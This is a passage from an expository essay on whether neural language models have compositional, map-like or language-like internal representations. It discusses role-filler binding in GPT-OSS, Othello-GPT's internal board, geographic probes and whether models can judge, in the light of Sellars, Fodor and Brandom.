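- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to the librarian shifts the word from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but changes the grammar differently in each. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. With sentences like these, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind. In the least clear comparison, which used relative clauses, the mismatched edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, and the matching ones 98% and 100%. Word order may therefore play some part, but grammatical role matters more.

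GPT-OSS's output depends in a regular way on which word has which role, even though no separate part of the vector is the word "clever". This is good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that the constituents of a tensor product cannot affect anything.

The structure is also less local than in print. When the researchers edited only the vectors of the word itself, replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to represent a word's identity mostly in the vectors of that word, and the sentence's structure across many tokens.

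### Pairs that the formula has never seen

DISCOVER can fit a network well even if the network has separate vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building networks with a random vector for each combination of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted these networks well, although they had no systematic way of binding letters to positions.

The researchers therefore withheld some combinations when fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it to sentences with "scientist" as the object but never as the subject, then test whether it could produce the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The formula can do this only if the network binds words to roles in a regular way, and it failed this test on the networks with random vectors.

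If the formula knows which words and roles are left over but not how they go together, it can only guess. With two unseen pairs a guess is right half the time, and with *n* pairs it is right once in *n*! times. GPT-OSS did much better than this in every task except arithmetic:

| Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy | Accuracy with the formula and two unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96% | 43% |
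| Syllogisms | 76% | 94% |
| Predicting the output of Python code | above 96% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 94% | 100% |
| Past to present tense | above 96% | 100% |
| Statement to question | above 96% | 100% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the test with unseen pairs used a narrower range of problems. This is why the formula could score higher than GPT-OSS on syllogisms. The researchers also tuned the method on the examples used for the last column, but separate test examples gave the same overall result.

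The arithmetic results show why the test is needed. The formula fitted the vectors and the edits worked, but there was no sign that the model binds numbers to positions systematically. An edit can succeed even if the network could not reuse the edited constituent elsewhere.

For the other tasks, the results support the claim that GPT-OSS uses role-filler binding. They do not show that it uses tensor products in particular, because several other ways of binding vectors are special cases of the same formula and DISCOVER would fit those too. The researchers also had to supply the roles, and the formula may contain information that GPT-OSS lacks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which McCoy co-wrote, argues that role-filler structure also explains why several other methods for studying networks succeed.

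### Networks that practise composition

The withheld combinations were new to the formula, but GPT-OSS's training data presumably included many sentences with scientists as subjects. A network can have regular representations of familiar combinations and still handle new ones badly. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks were trained to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was the object.

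Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to overcome this weakness in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each of Lake and Baroni's problems had a hidden grammar that turned made-up words into colours. Here is a miniature version:

```
dax          →  red
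wif          →  green
dax fep      →  red red
wif gazzer   →  green green green
```

From these examples, we can work out that "fep" means twice and "gazzer" means three times, so "dax gazzer" should give three reds. The network saw 14 examples in each problem and had to answer new questions without further training. Lake and Baroni reported that it generalised as systematically as people do, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

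Woydt and colleagues found in 2025 that the network was less systematic than this suggested. On one problem it got only 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

In November 2026, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues followed this up with a replication and more controlled tests in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They distinguish three levels of evidence. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new problems of the kind the network was trained on. Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the problems in controlled ways and checking whether the network still applies the rules. Grammar-level evidence, which they did not attempt to gather, would require recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal states and showing that it accounts for the answers.

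On the benchmark, their version of Lake and Baroni's network scored 95.2%. But 178 of the benchmark's 200 grammars used a combination of rule types that had also occurred in training, and most of the questions were short. When the researchers increased the length of the questions from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, even though the network's training had included questions of up to eight words. The network could still reproduce at least 99% of the worked examples in its input.

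The clearest failure involved two rules, one that reversed the order of its parts and one that kept it. The network could answer questions that applied the reversing rule three times in a row, but it got none right when the middle step used the order-keeping rule instead. When the researchers tested the inner part and the outer step separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. It had been trained on both rules and could apply each, but it could not combine the results.

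In another test, the word "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The worked examples never showed "dax" on its own, but together they implied this meaning. The network reproduced all the examples but then answered "dax" with a single colour. In training, every basic word had stood for exactly one colour.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar patterns without learning the rules behind them, and that this kind of training does not guarantee systematicity. Their conclusion seems right for the networks they tested. How the networks compare with people is less clear, since nobody has tested people on the new problems.

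### What small networks imply about large ones

The network that scored 95.2% was tiny. Its encoder and decoder had three layers each, its vectors had 128 numbers, and it was trained only on these puzzles. Doubling the length of the vectors added only about two percentage points, so a modest increase in size does not solve the problem. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that much larger models may have a similar weakness, which the size and variety of their training data could hide.

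Frontier models' work in mathematics makes a simple version of this suggestion hard to maintain. By late 2026 these models were writing long proofs of new theorems that pass a proof checker, a program that rejects any proof with an invalid step. To write such a proof, a model has to combine many rules correctly, including rules for "not" and "all", in an order it could not have copied from its training data.

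However, a model that writes a proof can write down each step and read it before continuing, whereas the small network had to answer the whole question without seeing its answers to the parts. So the proofs show that a model using its written steps can reason with logical operators, but not that any single activation vector has logical form.

### From the word "no" to negation

One of the tasks for GPT-OSS, the syllogism task, bears more directly on logical form. The model read premises such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and had to choose the first of four listed conclusions that followed from the premises. In this example, the answer is "No gamblers are polite agents."

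In the formula for this task, "No" is a filler like any other, bound to a role such as "quantifier of the first premise". GPT-OSS chose correctly 76% of the time. General knowledge would not have helped it much, since nothing about gamblers makes them likely or unlikely to be polite agents. So GPT-OSS seems to use the quantifiers to some extent. Edits could provide stronger evidence. If researchers changed only "No" to "All" in many different premises, and the model drew the right new conclusion each time, they would have found a constituent that works like a quantifier. The average success rate for all 31 types of edit does not show how well edits to quantifiers work.

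The premise given to GPT-OSS also contained the word "No", which is a further difficulty. A vector that represents a sentence has to record its words, including "no", whether or not the model uses them in inference. This is close to the first complaint Aydede found in Fodor and McLaughlin, that representing a structure is different from having it. A more informative test would look for the same constituent when the input contains no negative word. For example, a model given "The shelf is bare" might use its representation of that sentence as it would use its representation of "There is no cup on the shelf."

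### Probes that read out whole propositions

Other researchers use probes to find out what situation a network represents, and not only which words it has read. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), some of the texts listed the contents of several beakers and then described how they changed. The probe averaged the vectors for the words that had introduced a beaker, then chose the best match from a set of candidate sentences, each giving an amount and a colour for that beaker.

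This probe outputs a proposition, but the researchers supplied its form by writing the candidates. The network might store the same information in a more map-like way, with a slot for each beaker and a value in each slot. The probe also does not need "not", because each beaker has exactly one state, so choosing one candidate rules out the others.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) discusses propositional probes, which Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2024 for monitoring what a language model represents about the world. In one example, a text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and adds that the person in Canada is female. A model that relied on stereotypes would associate the CEO with *male*. The 2026 paper identifies a small part of the activation space from which researchers can read the correct pairing of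 the CEO with *female*. The overall structure of this part stays the same when they shuffle the text.

To get this right, a model has to bind two facts to the same person. That requires propositional form, because something in the model must refer to the CEO and something must characterise her. It doesn't require a logical operator, since one of Sellars's Humean systems could also go from "CEO in Canada" and "person in Canada female" to "CEO female".

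Chalmers, whose 1990 experiment turned codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones, proposes a more ambitious "thought logging" system in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would list an AI's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing that the door is open or wanting it to be open. The logger would work from a description of the AI's algorithms, and perhaps of its surroundings. Extended versions could record the AI's reasons for an attitude or the mechanism behind it.

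A log of this kind would consist of sentences whatever the format of the states it described, so it could be accurate even for a network that had no inner sentences. It would be evidence of logical form if entries containing "not", "or" and "all" predicted what the system later inferred, and if researchers could also use the log to identify the constituents that led to those inferences.

### Whether networks have symbols

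The results for GPT-OSS and the small networks bear on the argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) that the traditional behavioural evidence no longer shows that human thought uses symbols. That evidence was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do all of this to some degree. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

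Griffiths and colleagues rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the representations and processes it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). They suggest that logic and grammar describe the problem well, while the mind, like a network, may solve it approximately without using symbols. They acknowledge that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. Large language models also need trillions of words, while people need perhaps 10 to 100 million.

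This is a reasonable objection to arguing from behaviour alone, for much the same reason that Anderson gave about mental images. But a network's success counts against inner symbols only if the network has none. McCoy, who co-wrote both papers, reports in the later one that GPT-OSS has something like inner symbols. Griffiths and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that support for symbols at the algorithmic level could come from learning how networks produce the behaviour. Lake and Baroni's network, which Griffiths and colleagues also cite, has turned out to be weaker evidence for the latter's view than it seemed in 2025.

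McCoy and colleagues do not think that GPT-OSS simply implements a symbolic program. They prefer Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbolic systems without being exactly symbolic. One of their reasons is that the edits worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because an edit might also fail if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles. A better reason is that the separate decoder reconstructed sentences more accurately from the formula than from the model's own vectors. This suggests that the vectors contain a blurred version of the formula's exact structure. But the decoder only reconstructs sentences, and the apparent blur may be information that the model uses for something else.

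Whether such a system has a language of thought depends partly on how strictly we use the term. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, separates the claim that some representations are language-like from the claim that they are digital. He says a language-like system needs at least parts that work as subjects and predicates, combinations of these that work as simple sentences, and combinations of those that work as complex sentences. A digital system must also build its representations from a limited number of clearly distinct types of unit in a definite order, like letters in a line of print.

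Piccinini argues that the evidence from neuroscience rules out a digital language of thought in the brain, but supports one in which ordinary neural activity represents some things in a language-like way. Fodor had not accepted this possibility. When he agreed with Piccinini in 2005 that neural processes did not seem to be digital, he concluded that they were not computations at all.

The distinction is also useful for artificial networks. A computer stores GPT-OSS's numbers digitally, but the vector has no separate places for "clever" and "doctor", so their representations are not digits in Piccinini's sense. They could still be constituents of something language-like, which would suit Sellars better than Fodor. Piccinini notes that Sellars compared thinking with a calculating machine's operations only as a partial analogy, which leaves open whether thoughts are digital. For Sellars, a thought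 has to play the role of a sentence, and a vector could do that without looking like a sentence.

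## 2022–2026: map-like structure in trained networks, and what it would take for one to judge

While some researchers searched trained networks for words bound to roles, others looked for maps. A network has map-like structure if the relations among its internal states match the relations among things in some domain, such as the squares of a game board or the cities of a country. Churchland expected networks to work this way, and Sellars would have asked whether such a match amounts to picturing. The clearest example comes from a board game.

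### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, and a player needs to know the discs' current colours to work out which moves are legal.

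In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was given only as a list of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorization cannot explain this, because a second copy trained without any games that opened with C5 made almost as few errors.

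The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activation vectors. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough after all if they replaced the categories "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player about to move and that of the opponent. The change raised the probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. Coding the board this way makes sense for a network that must predict both players' moves, because it can use the same computation for each.

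To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even better for altered boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

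These edits are good evidence that the network's representation of the board helps produce its moves, though other things may too. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

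### A map or a list

The Othello experiments are better evidence of what the network represents than of the format it uses. A list with 64 entries, such as "C4: mine", would contain the same information as a map of the board, and changing one entry would have the same effect as changing one square. Li and colleagues found that the probe's vectors for the squares formed a rough grid, with neighbouring squares close together. But the untrained network produced a grid too, though a jumbled one, so this is weak evidence of a spatial layout.

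The representation has something like propositional form, whether it is a map or a list, because it picks out a square and characterises it. It also contains something that looks like negation. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to the direction for "someone has played here" (their average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite), so "empty" is coded roughly as "not played". But the word "not" can apply to any content, including content that already contains "or", and nobody has shown that reversing vectors works as general negation in this network.

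### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama-2, a language model from Meta. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the model and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest version of Llama-2 scored 0.91 on places they had not seen. The score was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

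A probe could score well even if the network contained no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's location during its own training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. Its predictions for those countries got worse but were still much better than chance. They tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map.

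*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives reasons for more caution. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to appear near and stay the same in every sentence. They scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, scored 0.79. Part of the signal came from spelling and vocabulary. Places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and places further west had vectors closer to those of American university names.

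Llama-2 did better, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of places in that country, would score about 0.96. Within countries, the smallest Llama-2 model ordered places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent, no set of vectors he tested did better than guessing the average.

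So Llama-2 seems to contain a good arrangement of countries and a poor arrangement of the places inside them. This could still be a map, just as a rough world map drawn from hints in books would be a map if someone used it to find their way. Barenholtz's results mainly show that we cannot learn from a successful probe whether the network uses its arrangement this way.

Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence about whether a model uses its map-like structure, from a single neuron that tracks dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a work, followed by "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different values changed which decade the model predicted. This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, but not that the model uses a whole timeline.

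### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how often months appear near each other in text. To a good approximation, that frequency depends only on the interval between the months, so March appears near May about as often as August appears near October.

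They proved that a method which learns word vectors from such counts will produce vectors that vary in waves. If we number the months from 1 to 12, the first two coordinates of month *m* are

*(a cos 30m°, a sin 30m°),*

where *a* is a constant. Each month is then 30 degrees further round a circle than the one before. To compare months *m* and *n*, we can multiply their matching coordinates and add the results, which gives

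*a² cos 30(m − n)°.*

This depends only on the interval between the months, as the counts do. Further coordinates go through two, three or more cycles a year, which adds ripples to the circle. Historical years don't repeat, so their vectors form a curve with two ends.

The months still formed a circle even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, and this is enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other kinds of symmetry, such as the one that arranges musical chords in a circle of fifths.

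If Karkada and colleagues are right, a network can acquire a circular arrangement of the months without any contact with the seasons. That explains where the structure comes from but leaves open whether the network uses it.

### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven answers. Then they moved the activations from one day to another in small steps and recorded the model's output at each step.

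When the researchers followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line through the middle, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They also searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and the path they found followed the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result for a model's estimates of numbers, which became too spread out when researchers steered in a straight line.

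This is better evidence of format than a probe can give, because it shows that positions between two points on the curve have the intermediate meanings. The order of the answers resembles mental rotation, but here the experimenters moved the activations step by step. When Llama answers by itself, it may go straight to Friday. As Anderson argued about mental images, a system can have an ordered set of states without passing through them in order.

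### When a correspondence counts as representation

Someone who looks hard enough can find a correspondence between almost any two complicated things, as the gravel and coloured blocks showed. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he divides exploitation into two requirements.

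The first is causal sensitivity, which means the system's processing must respond to the relations among its internal states. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and these differences happen to match something in the person's surroundings. The colour differences represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a study of how language models name capital cities. The researchers extracted a vector that a model added in certain layers when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the model tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the successes suggest that the model's output depends partly on the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector.

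The second requirement, success relevance, is that how well the system does its task must depend on how well its internal structure matches what it supposedly represents. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

Success relevance is difficult to establish for language models because the structure of text resembles the structure of the world. A model's vectors for cities might match the map only because they match patterns in what people write about cities. To tell whether the match with the map itself matters to the model's success, we have to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to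 predict what people write.

Williams thinks training determines a model's task. A model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when it gives a likely continuation. Many models then go through further training in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams holds that these models acquire the task of giving true answers, because the truth of an answer helped determine which habits the training reinforced.

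One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe. If they have not heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Williams could reply that adults who teach a child have the same limitation, yet we still say the child is learning what is true. This reply seems fair as long as the raters' beliefs usually respond to the facts. Some training does not depend on anyone's beliefs, for example when a computer checks whether a proof is valid.

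Williams also proposes an experiment. Patterns in text sometimes differ from the facts. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the facts or the text better, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. In the nearest existing study, from 2023, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for cities away from their true coordinates, and two models became worse at naming the cities' countries. But they did not compare this with an adjustment based on text, so we don't know whether the models' performance depended on their match with the facts or with the text.

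Othello-GPT meets both requirements more clearly. Its task is to predict legal moves, and after its internal board is edited, its success depends on how well that board matches the moves allowed. It also works with boards that cannot occur in any game, so it can hardly be relying on memory of which moves tend to follow others.

### Imagining letters

In the 1989 experiments by Finke and colleagues, people built an umbrella in their minds from the letters D and J. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models this kind of task. They used 12 original items and wrote 48 new ones, so that the models could not have read all the answers. In one new item, you imagine two lowercase o's that touch, then put a third o on top in the centre and a v underneath. The result looks like an ice cream or a bunch of balloons.

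A hundred people each heard 15 of the 60 items and answered without drawing anything. Other people then rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended result, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The final score was the average of their ratings and the researchers' own.

| Participant | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
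| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating pictures as it went | 2.77 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Of the top four models, all but o3 beat people by a margin that met the paper's corrected threshold for statistical significance. GPT-5 did much better when it could write out more reasoning before answering. McCarty and Morales infer that sentence-like representations may be enough for a task that psychologists thought required pictures.

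### Whether the models did without pictures

Part of the inference is right, and we can see why without testing a model. Suppose we describe the capital D by three points. Its straight side runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and its curve bulges out to (1, 1). To turn a point 90 degrees to the left, we replace *(x, y)* with *(−y, x)*:

```
(0, 0)  →  ( 0, 0)
(0, 2)  →  (-2, 0)
(1, 1)  →  (-1, 1)
```

The straight side is now horizontal with the curve above it, so the letter has become a dome. Hanging a J from the middle of the flat side, at (−1, 0), gives the dome a hooked handle. Anyone who knows from a description what umbrellas look like can name the result. Every step uses only written symbols, so the task does not require a picture. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that language cannot effectively replace the continuous changes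 involved in mental rotation. That may be true of how people rotate things, but a calculation with coordinates gives the same result.

It is less clear that the models worked this way. They received and produced words, but Othello-GPT received only lists of moves and still developed something like a board, so we cannot infer the format of a model's internal representations from its inputs and outputs. McCarty and Morales acknowledge that the models may use spatial representations and that training on images may have helped. A model trained only on text would best test whether language is enough. Qwen 3, which was trained only on text, had the lowest score, and none of the models with downloadable weights did as well as people.

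The drop in o3's score when it generated pictures is also weak evidence against pictures. Image generators often make mistakes when combining several parts, and a bad picture would mislead even a system that was good at using pictures. The benefit of extra reasoning does suggest that written steps contribute something, although more steps also give the model more computation of every kind.

The task may be a poor test of imagery, in people as well as in models. The vividness of participants' imagery did not predict their scores, and the one participant who reported no imagery came fifth out of 100.

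Success on this task also doesn't imply a general ability to reason about space. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy on a test of 90-degree mental rotation ranged from 3.5% for the model GLM to 40.1% for Claude. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot and of what came into view, then asked what the person would see at the end. People got every answer right, while the models struggled. The models' activations contained the direction the person was facing, but the models seemed unable to bind it to the thing seen there, which is a failure of role-filler binding more than a lack of spatial information.

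### A geometry that is not a picture

Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, start by distinguishing spatial structure from pictures. They added a workspace to a small language model. For each object, the workspace has five numbers for position, direction and size, and 32 for shape. If a triangle is at (−0.6, 0), a cup is at (0.2, 0), and the instruction is to move the triangle 0.8 to the right, the model should change the triangle's position to (0.2, 0) and leave its shape unchanged. The model then answers questions such as whether the triangle is inside the cup, without access to the earlier text, so it has to rely on the workspace.

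The workspace resembles an object file, with an entry for each thing and separate places for different features. It isn't iconic in Fodor's sense, because half of an object's numbers do not represent half of the object, and it isn't a sentence either. It has no entry for "there is no cup", so the language model has to supply any negation when it answers. This is close to the division Sellars made between an image-model and the thoughts about it. But Magnan and Kozlowski designed the division into their system, so its presence there does not show that an ordinary language model has one.

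### Picturing without judging

Sellars never wrote about networks like these, so applying his distinctions to them extends his view. Othello-GPT resembles the robot he described in 1960. Its internal states correspond to the squares of a board because of how it updates them after each move, and it uses them to produce the next move. Sellars called this kind of correspondence picturing. One difference is that a computer generated the 20 million games at random, so there were no physical discs for the states to correspond to, only game positions.

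A language model's map of cities is further removed from its subject, since the model was trained only on text. For Sellars this need not matter. A historian's sentences about Julius Caesar can picture events in Rome even though the historian knows of them only from other people's writing. Similarly, writers' habits connect the word "Paris" with Paris, and training connects the model's states with the word. So a decodable map is some evidence of picturing, and stronger evidence if editing the map changes the model's answers. It is still uncertain how much of the map pictures places and how much pictures patterns of words.

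Judging differs from picturing because a judgement must be able to serve as a premise, and someone must be able to deny or correct it. Othello-GPT goes from a board to a set of moves as Sellars's deer goes from smoke to fire, and nothing in the experiments requires it to represent the rule connecting the two. It has a state for "C4 is mine" but no known way to represent "either C4 or D4 is mine".

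Othello-GPT does something like correction. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in a middle layer's representation of the board, and the next layer changed it back, presumably because the earlier moves were still available. They had to repeat the edit at later layers to make it last. But this may be no more than what a thermostat does when it restores a temperature that someone has disturbed. For Sellars, correcting a judgement involves a standard that the judgement failed to meet, and Othello-GPT has no way to treat its first answer as a mistake.

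### Whether a language model can judge

Chatbots do much more of what a judgement requires. If someone tells a chatbot that Chicago is not south of Urbana, it can accept the correction, withdraw a conclusion that depended on the mistake, and explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for judgement.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well. In that theory, words get their meaning from norms and from their roles in inference, not from a relation to things in the world, so a system can use language meaningfully even if it has only learned how expressions relate to one another. Arai and Tsugawa think human ratings during training help provide the norms, and they propose that truth for such a model is a matter of consensus. They acknowledge that Brandom's theory is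 in tension with the way networks process language.

They also make the stronger claim that language models produce meaning without representing the external world. The experiments on maps make that doubtful, and an inferentialist doesn't have to accept it, since Sellars combined inferential roles with picturing.

Critics object that a language model doesn't really follow norms. Murray Shanahan, whom Arai and Tsugawa cite, denies that a model has any notion of truth, because it cannot use the concept in anything like the way people do. Brandom's emphasis on commitments suggests a related objection, that ratings change what a model tends to say, but a model that contradicts itself in a new conversation does not have to answer for what it said in the last one.

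In Sellars's account of how children learn to speak, adults first correct a child who does not yet understand the rules. Training a model on human ratings resembles this stage. A model that can state a rule, apply it to its own answer and withdraw the answer if it breaks the rule has at least some of the abilities a child develops later. Whether a model also needs a lasting place in a community in order to judge depends on how much of Brandom's theory we accept, and experiments on activations can't settle that.

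Another objection is that models trained only on text lack contact with the world. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages passing through it. It can send a sensible reply about coconuts, but Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means because it has never encountered one. By Sellars's standard, too, a text-only model has only the inferential part of a word's role and lacks the links to perception and action.

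In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reject this objection. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including carrying information about the world, affecting behaviour and having a structure that mirrors what they represent. But they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

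The objection is strongest against models that have only text, and many systems now have more. Williams mentions a robot with a language model that can respond to a spilled drink by finding a sponge and wiping it up. Such a system has a version of all three parts of a word's role. Adding a camera and an arm does not by itself change the format of the model's activation vectors, so whether a system can judge depends partly on its connections to perception and action, not only on the format of its representations.

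Sellars's verbal behaviourism identifies thinking mainly with speaking. By that standard, the best candidates for a language model's judgements are the sentences it writes while working on a problem, so it may also be a mistake to look for the judgement in a single vector. These sentences have logical form, later steps can use them as premises, and the model can go back and reject one. The maps in its activations could help to produce these sentences, as an image-model helps to produce a thought in Sellars's account of perception.

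Researchers could test for this connection by moving a city on a model's internal map and asking many kinds of questions about it. If the connection exists, the model should name a different country, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, but it should also change its answers about distances and directions, deny statements it accepted before, and draw new conclusions when it plans a route.
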